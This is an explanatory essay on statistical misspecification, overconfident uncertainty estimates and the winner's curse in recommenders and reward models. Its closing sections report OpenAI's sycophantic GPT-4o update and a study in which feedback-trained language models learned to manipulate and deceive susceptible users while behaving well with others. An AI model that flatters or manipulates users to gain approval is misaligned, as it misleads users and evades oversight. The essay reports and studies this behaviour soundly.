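$$\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid y)}{P(\theta_2 \mid y)} = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \times \frac{p_{\theta_1}(y)}{p_{\theta_2}(y)}$$

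The true distribution doesn't appear in this formula. Updating compares members of the family with each other, and no step checks whether any of them is right.

Suppose an analyst considers only two hypotheses about tutorials, that 30% of viewers finish them or that 60% do, and gives them equal prior probability. The truth is 50%. If 50 of the first 100 viewers finish, the odds in favour of 60% are

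$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{50} \approx 790$$

If 500 of the first 1,000 finish, the odds are about $10^{29}$ to 1. The log of the odds grows by an average of 0.067 per view, the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the truth (0.087 and 0.020). The analyst would be practically certain of a false hypothesis because the only alternative was even further from the truth.

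*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior for a larger family also concentrates near the members with the smallest divergence from the truth. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumption about the prior is not enough to guarantee this. Approximate methods don't avoid the problem either. Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution to save computation, and Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that this simpler distribution centres on the same value as the exact posterior.

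A narrow, bell-shaped posterior is not evidence that the model fits. Cosma Shalizi notes in a review of a monograph on misspecification that estimates often follow a normal distribution even when the model is badly wrong, because the central limit theorem is so robust.

### Ten times more certain of the wrong ranking

The tutorials and cliffhangers show what this does to a ranking. Completion rates of 80% and 50% correspond to log-odds of 1.39 and 0, so the model that equates finishing with satisfaction puts cliffhangers ahead by 1.39. With $n$ independent views of each kind, the standard error of this gap is

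$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n \times 0.5 \times 0.5} + \frac{1}{n \times 0.8 \times 0.2}}$$

| Views of each kind | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.76 to 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 0.032 | 1.32 to 1.45 |

The true gap in satisfaction is −1.25, since tutorials satisfy 70% of viewers and cliffhangers 40%. After 100 views, the estimate is about four standard errors above zero, which most analysts would consider conclusive. After 10,000 views, it is 43 standard errors above zero, so the platform appears about ten times as certain of a ranking that is still just as wrong.

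Some recommenders try alternatives only while they are uncertain which option is best, so this certainty would soon lead them to stop showing tutorials.

The interval from 1.32 to 1.45 is sound as a statement about completion. Viewers do finish cliffhangers more often, and 10,000 independent views are enough to measure the difference accurately. The error comes from reading the interval as a statement about satisfaction. Misspecification can also make an interval too narrow even for the quantity the model measures.

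### Intervals of the wrong width

How much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next depends on two quantities. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the data from independent unit $i$, such as one user. Its derivative $\ell_i'(\theta)$, called the score, shows how strongly that unit's data pulls the estimate up or down. Then define, at the pseudo-true parameter,

$$H = -E[\ell_i''(\theta^*)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = \text{Var}[\ell_i'(\theta^*)]$$

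$H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how quickly the fit gets worse as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. $J$ is how much the pull varies between units. At the estimate $\hat\theta$, the scores of all $n$ units add up to zero. Approximating their sum by a straight line near $\theta^*$ gives

$$0 \approx \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i'(\theta^*) - nH(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \quad\text{so}\quad \hat\theta - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i'(\theta^*)$$

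The sum on the right has variance $nJ$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} J\, H^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J = H$ and the formula reduces to $H^{-1}/n$, so comparing $J$ with $H$ also tests the model. The Bayesian posterior variance is about $H^{-1}/n$ whether or not the model is correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, conclude that under misspecification, a 95% posterior interval may not contain even the pseudo-true parameter 95% of the time.

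Many views on a recommendation platform come from the same person, which is an obvious source of trouble. Suppose 100 users watch 100 tutorials each and finish half of them overall. Some people finish most things they start, so suppose also that any two views by the same user have a correlation of 0.1. With the user as the unit and the completion rate as $\theta$, $H$ is $100/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 400$. If the views were independent, $J$ would also be 400, but the correlation multiplies it by $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$, so $J$ is 4,360.

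$$\text{assumed: } \sqrt{\frac{1}{100 \times 400}} = 0.005 \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \sqrt{\frac{4360}{100 \times 400^2}} = 0.0165$$

The 10,000 views carry only as much information as about 920 independent ones. A model that treats them as independent produces 95% intervals that are less than a third as wide as they should be and contain the true completion rate only about 45% of the time.

Collecting more views from the same people makes this worse. With 10,000 views per user, the assumed standard error falls to 0.0005, but the actual one falls only to 0.0158 because the sample still has just 100 people. The 95% intervals would then contain the true value about 5% of the time.

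Besides correlation, a wrong assumption about spread can make a model overconfident. Hoff and Wakefield simulated data in which the spread of an outcome grew with its average, and fitted a regression that assumed a constant spread. The estimated slope converged to the right value, but with 500 observations, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true slope only 68% of the time.

Misspecification can also make intervals too wide, which wastes data but is less dangerous than making them too narrow. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023) explain in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* that the posterior variance can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sandwich variance. Suppose 1,000 users each watch one tutorial and one cliffhanger, and finishing one has a correlation of 0.3 with finishing the other. An analyst who treats the two sets of views as coming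 from different people gets a standard error of 0.020 for the difference in completion rates. The correct standard error is 0.017, because users who finish both videos raise both rates equally and so don't change the difference.

### Corrections that fix only the width

The most direct correction is to estimate $H$ and $J$ from the data and use the sandwich variance. This works well in large samples. In Hoff and Wakefield's simulation with 500 observations, it raised coverage (how often the intervals contain the right value) from 68% to about 93%. With ten observations, coverage was 65% to 69%, because the estimate of $J$ was unreliable and usually too low. Hoff and Wakefield propose a Bayesian sandwich posterior, which treats the variance of the score as another unknown and averages over its possible values. This raised coverage with ten observations to 87%, or 95% when they had accurate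 prior information about the slope.

Another approach reduces the influence of the data. A tempered, or generalised Bayesian, posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p_\theta(y)^{\eta}\, P(\theta)$$

With $\eta = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With $\eta = 0.5$, each observation counts as half an observation, and the posterior variance roughly doubles. For the 100 users, the right value is $H/J$, or about 0.09, so eleven views count as one.

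Analysts seldom know the right value of $\eta$ in advance. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways to choose it. SafeBayes picks the value that gives the best predictions of each new observation from the earlier ones. Two other methods match the information in the posterior to a benchmark. The fourth, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data many times and adjusts $\eta$ until about 95% of the 95% intervals contain the original estimate. It came closest to the stated coverage overall, as expected, since it is the only one that aims for coverage directly. In some of their examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods.

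A single learning rate also can't give every interval the right width if the model has several parameters. On a platform where users' habits differ, the interval for an average completion rate may need a learning rate of 0.09, while the interval for a comparison of tutorials and cliffhangers watched by the same people needs one of about 1.4.

The infinitesimal jackknife avoids this limitation by calculating a separate standard error for each quantity of interest. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, developed the Bayesian version. It estimates how much the result would change if one unit counted slightly more. Take many draws $\theta^{(t)}$ from the posterior, and let $g$ be the quantity of interest. The influence of user $k$ among $K$ users is approximately

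$$I_k = K\,\text{Cov}_t\!\left(\ell_k(\theta^{(t)}),\; g(\theta^{(t)})\right)$$

If the draws that fit user $k$'s data best also tend to have a high $g$, giving that user more weight would raise the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the users' influences on the estimate, divided by $\sqrt K$. For the 100 users, this gives the correct figure, about 0.0165, but only if the analyst groups the views by user. Treating each view as a separate unit would give 0.005 again.

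In large samples, this gives the same answer as the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data. In *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Luo and Ji (2026) compared the two methods on simulated data of the kind psychologists use. The data had more extreme values than the model allowed for, and its spread varied. Luo and Ji estimated an indirect effect, the part of one variable's influence on another that passes through a third.

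| Observations | Posterior: understatement of the standard error | Posterior: coverage | Jackknife: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62% | 71% | 93% |
| 500 | 74% | 59% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 58% | 94% |

The ordinary posterior became more overconfident as the data grew. The jackknife also understated the standard error, by 32% to 51%, but a few datasets with extreme values account for much of that gap, and its coverage was still close to 95%. The jackknife was about ten times faster than the bootstrap. It may work less well in recommenders that learn a separate set of numbers for each user. Giordano and Broderick argue that in models with many such secondary parameters, the method no longer converges to exactly the right answer, although it can remain a good approximation.

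None of these methods corrects a wrong estimate. Luo and Ji counted an interval as correct if it contained the average estimate across their simulated datasets, so their coverage figures don't show whether that average was close to the truth. This is normal in the field. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) defines well-calibrated intervals as those that contain the pseudo-true value as often as they should.

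Suppose the 10,000 tutorial views and the 10,000 cliffhanger views each come from 100 users, with no overlap between the two groups and the same correlation as before. The corrected standard error of the gap in log-odds is then 0.106 instead of 0.032, and the 95% interval runs from 1.18 to 1.59, more than three times as wide as before. This interval fairly reflects the platform's uncertainty about completion. But cliffhangers are still 13 standard errors ahead on completion, and the true gap in satisfaction is still −1.25.

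Tempering can change where the posterior is centred in one special case. An average of several wrong hypotheses sometimes predicts better than any one of them, and the posterior may then remain spread over them instead of settling on the closest one, the pseudo-true parameter. Wu and Martin report that a small enough learning rate can prevent this, but the pseudo-true parameter may still be wrong about satisfaction.

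### Ensembles that share an error

Engineers often train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a large neural network trained from different random starting points, and treat the spread of the copies' predictions as uncertainty about the model.

Write member $i$'s prediction as the truth plus an error $b$ that all members share and an error $e_i$ of its own. The spread is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{truth} + b + e_i) = \text{Var}(e_i)$$

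and the shared error drops out. Ten networks that all equate finishing with satisfaction might estimate satisfaction with cliffhangers at between 79% and 81%. They agree to within two points, and every one of them is about forty points too high. Training a hundred more would not reveal this.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate the effect on a simple artificial problem. They trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data has almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data is noisy. All ten networks smoothed over the oscillations in nearly the same way, so the ensemble showed little model uncertainty on the left, where its error was largest. Each network also estimated how noisy the data was, and on the left these estimates were far too high because they included the network's own error.

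If a satisfaction model represents its errors as unpredictability in users, a platform's engineers may wrongly conclude that they can't reduce the errors, when a better model would remove much of the error.

A bigger network is not a complete solution. The family of networks in this example could in principle represent the true curve, but the training methods that keep networks from memorising noise also push them towards smooth curves. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the reported uncertainty about the model as a lower bound and checking for bias separately.

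Ensembles also miss some ordinary sampling error, because every member learns from the same dataset. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variation by training networks on 20 different datasets, and the ensemble's spread was clearly smaller. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also attributes the spread to the randomness of training, but finds that this randomness appears to account for the larger part of the uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles often work well. Neither result addresses errors caused by an assumption that all the members share.

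Language models used as recommenders have similar limits. *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) averages a model's predictions over five prompts. It applies ensembles and related methods only to fine-tuned models, because these methods can't be used with a model as supplied. Varying the prompt can expose sensitivity to wording, but every prediction comes from the same model, so its errors about users could affect all of them.

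An ensemble is more informative if its members make different assumptions. One model could learn from survey answers, another from completions and a third from an anchor signal such as "See less often". They would probably disagree about cliffhangers, and engineers could then see where the choice of response model matters. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all three could share an error.

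### What conformal intervals cover

Conformal prediction is useful here because its guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. The simplest version sets aside some survey answers, measures how far the model's predictions are from them, and finds the margin that contains 90% of the errors (with a small adjustment for sample size). Adding this margin to either side of each new prediction gives intervals that contain at least 90% of new answers on average, though the intervals are wide if the model is bad. Jiménez and colleagues say this guarantee holds for any model and any sample size.

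The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the ones set aside, and a platform can set aside only the answers it received. Suppose a model can predict satisfaction to within one star for 90% of people who reply to a survey but only 50% of those who don't. If 2% reply, an interval of one star either side of the prediction covers 90% of respondents but only about 51% of all users. A new batch of survey answers would show 90% coverage again, because the same sort of people would reply.

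Reweighting the answers has the same limits here as it does for survey averages. The intervals also cover users' answers rather than their satisfaction, so they don't correct for careless or mistaken answers.

The 90% coverage is also an average. Intervals that cover 97% of answers about tutorials and 83% of answers about cliffhangers meet the guarantee if there are equally many answers about each. A platform can calibrate each kind separately, but it needs to know which kinds to separate, and it will have fewer answers for each.

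If viewers answer yes or no and 70% of tutorial viewers are satisfied, a set that has to contain each viewer's answer 90% of the time must usually include both "yes" and "no". Such a set is correct, but it doesn't tell the platform whether the satisfaction rate is 70% or 50%, and the ranking depends on that rate.

### How uncertainty estimates perform in recommenders

Researchers usually test uncertainty estimates in recommenders by checking whether predictions with high uncertainty are less accurate. *Estimating and evaluating the uncertainty of rating predictions and top-n recommendations* (Coscrato and Bridge, 2023) compared nine methods on 25 million film ratings from MovieLens and 100 million from Netflix. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error for five of these methods.

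| Source of the uncertainty estimate | MovieLens | Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| A linear model trained to predict the errors | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| A model that gives each star rating a probability | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Variance of the film's past ratings | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Scarcity of ratings for the film | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Disagreement among an ensemble of five | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The ensemble's average prediction was the most accurate of all the models tested, but disagreement among its five models was almost no help in identifying which predictions were wrong. Oddly, the five models disagreed more about films with many ratings than about films with few. A likely explanation is that training leaves the numbers for a rarely rated film close to their starting values, which are near zero in every model. The models would then agree because they have all learned little about the film.

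The methods ranked differently on lists of recommended films, which contain only the films with the highest predicted ratings. The linear error model performed poorly, and the ensemble was still among the worst. Removing the films with the most uncertain predictions made the lists more accurate for only two of the nine methods on both datasets, and for one more on Netflix alone. An uncertainty estimate that works for individual ratings can therefore work badly for choosing what to recommend.

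Ensembles did much better in an earlier study of recommenders that learn from interactions instead of ratings. Coscrato and Bridge (2022), in *Recommendation Uncertainty in Implicit Feedback Recommender Systems*, divided users into ten groups by the average uncertainty of their recommendations and measured accuracy in each group. Accuracy fell as ensemble disagreement rose, on both MovieLens and Pinterest data. Counting a user's past interactions worked about as well, and gave the strongest relationship on MovieLens. A Bayesian neural network's recommendations on MovieLens were more accurate for the users it was less certain about. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since it may be easier to identify users whom a system serves badly than its individual mistakes.

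Both studies measure error against recorded ratings or interactions, so neither would detect a false assumption about what those records mean. Methods that learn from a model's past errors, such as the one that performed best on MovieLens ratings, can account for bias that ensembles miss. To account for such bias in a satisfaction model, they would need to learn from errors in predicting survey answers, and a platform can observe those errors only for people who reply.

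## Why the top-scored items disappoint

A satisfaction model may score thousands of videos, but users see only the few with the highest scores. On average, those few are worse than the model predicts, even if its errors average zero across the whole catalogue, because a video reaches the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. This is known as the optimiser's curse or the winner's curse, the latter name coming from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

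### A hundred videos

Suppose a platform has 100 videos whose true satisfaction rates average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The model estimates each rate with an independent error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true rates and the errors are normally distributed, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.141$. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top video's predicted satisfaction is about $0.50 + 2.51 \times 0.141 = 0.85$.

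Its true satisfaction is only about 0.68. Half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between videos and half from error, so on average only half of an estimate's distance from the mean is real. With $\mu$ for the mean, $\tau$ for the true spread and $\sigma$ for the error,

$$E[s \mid \hat s] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat s - \mu) = 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.35 \approx 0.68$$

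The model is still useful, since a video picked at random would satisfy only 50% of viewers. But a platform that expected 85% would get about 18 percentage points less. The shortfall grows with the number of videos, because a longer list contains more large overestimates.

| Videos to choose from | Predicted satisfaction of the top video | True satisfaction | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
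| 100 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Better estimates shrink the problem quickly. With 100 videos and an error of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the overestimate falls to about 0.01.

The platform could also correct its forecast by moving every estimate halfway towards 0.50. That would turn 0.85 into about 0.68 but wouldn't change which video comes first. The correction also wouldn't work if the model overrated a whole category, because the errors in that category would no longer average zero.

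### Gains that exist only in the model

A company that uses a model to choose its decisions may also use a model to estimate how much those decisions helped. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found this practice in 53 of 55 relevant papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science*. Thirty-five of those papers used the same model for both.

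Bastani and colleagues measured the danger in a simulation of refugee resettlement. Two earlier research groups had proposed assigning refugees to cities by their predicted chance of finding work there, and had estimated that employment would rise by 22% to 75%. The team simulated 43 locations, each with a fixed capacity. A refugee's chance of a job depended on the person and on the location, but nobody was especially suited to any one location, so every way of filling the capacity gave the same expected employment. The team trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000, over 250 runs. With one of the earlier groups' methods, which uses boosted decision trees, the estimated gain was around 60%, but the true gain was zero.

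Bastani and colleagues show that such estimates can be unsound even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, the historical assignments were random, the model family is wide enough to contain the truth, and researchers used separate data for choosing and for grading. Researchers often cite these conditions to defend their estimates.

Their example of misspecification has a single setting $t$ between 0 and 1, which on a video platform might be how sensational a title is. Suppose satisfaction rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls sharply to 0 at $t = 1$. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, evenly spread data and gets a slope of 0.95. The line is accurate on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.03, but its highest prediction is 0.95 at $t = 1$, where true satisfaction is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data would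 have the same slope, so it would appear to confirm the wrong prediction.

A well-specified model can also mislead, because training usually includes regularisation, which pulls parameters towards zero to keep the model from fitting noise. Suppose almost all past refugees went to city B, and some trait helps people find work equally in cities A and B. The data barely distinguishes a trait that helps everywhere from one that helps only in B, so a common form of regularisation splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people who lack the trait would do better in A. Training on new samples will repeat this mistake until there is enough data on A.

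The team considers inverse propensity weighting valid if the assignment probabilities are known and the test data is separate from the training data. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because it counts only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them. With 43 equally likely locations, that would be only about 23 of 1,000.

A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise by starting from the model's predictions and using the observed outcomes to correct them. If the new policy chooses $\pi(x)$ for a person with features $x$, who actually received option $t$ with probability $p$ and had outcome $y$, that person contributes

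$$\hat Q(x, \pi(x)) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[t = \pi(x)]}{p}\,\bigl(y - \hat Q(x, t)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the model's prediction, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the policy's choice matches what happened and 0 otherwise. The average over many people is unbiased even if $\hat Q$ is badly wrong, because the second term cancels its errors.

For a satisfaction model, the choice of $y$ matters as much as the formula, because a valid method estimates whatever the platform recorded, which may not be satisfaction. On the invented platform, a model that equates finishing with satisfaction predicts 0.80 for cliffhangers. If $y$ is completion, the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 0.80. If $y$ is a survey answer and everybody replies, the correction averages −0.40 and the estimate falls to the true figure of 0.40.

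Grading with a second model, as in the Google experiment described earlier, doesn't solve this if both models overrate the same videos.

The reported gains in refugee employment may still be real. Bastani and colleagues say their simulation doesn't show that the earlier assignments were ineffective. After they shared their criticism, one of the two groups produced new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes, to establish the gains more rigorously.

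### Subtracting the uncertainty

In the hundred-video example, every estimate was equally uncertain. On a real platform, new and rarely shown items have much larger errors, so they are overrepresented at the top. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) illustrates this with two restaurants, one rated 5.0 by five reviewers and the other 4.8 by a thousand. A system that ranks only by average rating picks the first, although the second seems the safer choice.

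Pessimistic scoring ranks items by an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty:

$$\text{pessimistic score} = \hat s - \kappa\, u$$

The uncertainty $u$ is usually a standard error or the width of the posterior, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose eight of ten viewers are satisfied with a new video and 750 of 1,000 with an established one. The estimates are 0.80 and 0.75, with standard errors of 0.126 and 0.014. With $\kappa = 1$, the scores are 0.67 and 0.74, so the established video comes first. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman et al., 2021) gives the general principle as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world.

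Jeunen and Goethals applied the idea to recommenders in *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation* (2021) and extended their experiments in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (2022). They used RecoGym, a simulator of shoppers on a retail website. An existing recommender suggested products to each shopper in proportion to how often that shopper had viewed them, and sometimes chose at random instead. Jeunen and Goethals varied the share of random choices from none to all, and the catalogue from 10 products to 250. In the experiments on disappointment, each training set covered 10,000 shoppers and about 800,000 recommendations.

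Ridge regression, a linear model with regularisation, was then used to estimate the probability that a shopper would click on each product. Its Bayesian version also gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The researchers tested two recommenders on new simulated shoppers whose true click probabilities were known. One recommended the product with the highest estimate, and the other recommended the product with the highest lower bound.

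The items with the highest estimates received fewer clicks than predicted under every existing recommender tested. With 250 products and no random choices, the click rate was 1.6%, and the model overestimated it by 5.2 percentage points, more than three times the true rate. Yet the models slightly underestimated clicks on average in the training data, so comparing average predictions with the logs would not have revealed the problem.

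In that setting, pessimism removed the average disappointment and raised the click rate by 28%, to about 2%. It helped most where random recommendations and training data were scarce and the catalogue was large. When the existing recommender chose entirely at random, pessimism improved the forecasts but hardly changed the click rate, because the estimates were about equally uncertain and so stayed in the same order.

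These figures depend on a well-chosen penalty. Too large a penalty makes the forecasts too low, and a large enough one can always remove the average disappointment without improving the recommendations. The researchers could tune the penalty against the simulator's known truth, while a platform would have to rely on live tests. A catalogue of 250 products is also tiny by commercial standards, and the only reward was a click.

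### Lower bounds for a whole list

Cief and colleagues extended pessimism from single recommendations to ranked lists. There are so many possible lists that a platform will have shown most of them rarely or never, so it can't estimate each one directly. Their method calculates a lower bound for every item and combines the bounds using a model of how people read a list.

In the cascade model, a user reads from the top and stops at the first item they click. If item $a_k$ attracts a click with probability $\theta_{a_k}$ when the user reads it, the chance of a click somewhere in a list of $K$ items is

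$$V = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - \theta_{a_k}\right)$$

Replacing each $\theta$ with its lower bound gives a lower bound on $V$ for the list. For example, two items that each attract half of all readers give $V = 0.75$. If both lower bounds are 0.4, the bound for the list is 0.64.

One way to calculate the bounds requires no assumption about how attractive items usually are. If $n$ users have seen an item, the lower bound is its click rate minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.05$, an item shown once and clicked once has a lower bound below zero, while one clicked 500 times in 1,000 has a lower bound of 0.46. The team also developed Bayesian bounds, which use typical click rates estimated from the rest of the catalogue. They report that their approach beat both inverse propensity weighting and ranking by plain estimates on four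 real datasets.

Later work, such as *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), has studied pessimism in systems that learn by inverse propensity weighting.

A pessimistic recommender avoids uncertain items, so it collects little data on them and they stay uncertain. Systems that learn as they go often give uncertain items a bonus instead. Jeunen and Goethals see the two approaches as complementary, since pessimism suits decisions based on a fixed set of logs and optimism suits gathering new data. They leave combining them to future work.

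### Overrated categories with plenty of data

Pessimistic scoring penalises estimates that might be wrong because data is scarce, so it barely corrects the score of a category that the response model overrates and users have watched many times. The table shows this for the model that equates finishing a video with satisfaction, after 10,000 independent views of each kind.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Score with $\kappa = 2$ | True satisfaction |
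|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffhangers | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.792 | 0.40 |
| Tutorials | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.70 |

No value of $\kappa$ fixes the order. With equal views, a completion rate of 80% has a slightly smaller standard error than one of 50%, so increasing the penalty puts cliffhangers further ahead. The effect is much larger if the old recommender favoured cliffhangers and collected only 100 views of tutorials. The tutorials' standard error would then be 0.05 and their score 0.40. Pessimism would penalise the better videos because the old recommender had rarely shown them.

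Cief and colleagues acknowledge that lower bounds may not help when the estimates are poor everywhere. They expect better results in practice because existing recommenders already show valuable items more often, so those items have plenty of data and tight bounds. This reasoning depends on the old recommender having measured value correctly. If it promoted cliffhangers because people finished them, the overrated items have the tightest bounds.

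Another of the team's models of list reading has the same weakness. It scores a list by the probability that the user clicks an item and then leaves satisfied. The platform never observes whether the user was satisfied, so the model treats leaving after a click as a sign of satisfaction. A user who gives up in frustration after a misleading result would therefore count as satisfied. More cautious estimates of click rates would not correct this, because the team calculates lower bounds only for how attractive the items are and takes the probability of leaving at each position as known.

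To catch errors of this kind, the penalty would need a separate term for possible bias in each category. Completions alone can't supply that term, but even a small survey could. If 200 randomly chosen viewers of cliffhangers all answered and 40% were satisfied, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points, easily small enough to show that an estimate of 80% is wrong.

### Choosing the best of many responses

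Chat assistants can run into the winner's curse within a single conversation. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model generates $N$ candidate responses, a reward model trained to predict how good people find a response scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ makes the candidates more likely to include a good response, but also a bad one that the reward model overrates.

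With the hundred videos, choosing from a longer list still led to a better choice, even though the disappointment grew. In best-of-N sampling, quality can fall as $N$ grows. Suppose 1% of responses are wrong but contain a feature that makes the reward model score them above every good response. The chance that the candidates include at least one of these responses is 15% when $N = 16$ and over 99% when $N = 512$.

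Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty on unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers for typical responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they used its error to measure how unfamiliar a response is and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

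The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the questions came from three sets of reasoning problems with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 candidates. The small network had trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
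|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone reached 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with more candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only slightly. The penalty works, but the last row suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing typical responses. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model gave the best results.

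Like the penalty on scarce data, a penalty on unfamiliarity can identify strange responses that the reward model scores too highly, but not ordinary ones that it consistently overrates. If people often reward flattery, flattering answers will be familiar as well as highly scored.

Using several models doesn't remove this blind spot either. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits a set of human preferences into separate parts and trains a language model on each. The system then favours responses to which even the least favourable model gives a high probability. The paper reports better results than ordinary direct preference optimisation for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. This method protects against quirks in one part of the data, but not against a liking for flattery,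 which would appear in every part. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better response is always more likely to win.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

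OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals, and how it weights them affects the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and didn't estimate how much of the problem the ratings caused.

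OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In live tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

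The live test was a weak check on the thumbs-up signal because both relied on users' immediate approval. Suppose users approve of 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones. Training on approval then pushes the model towards flattery, and a test that measures approval shows a ten-point improvement. More ratings would only make that result more precise. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model's behaviour rather than how much they liked an answer.

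OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI checks a model before release, and they do not rule out using thumbs-up ratings in training.

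Whether flattery counts as an error in estimating satisfaction depends partly on when users judge the answer. Someone may sincerely like a flattering answer when they read it and regret following its advice a week later. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

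A few months before the episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely show up in an average over all users.

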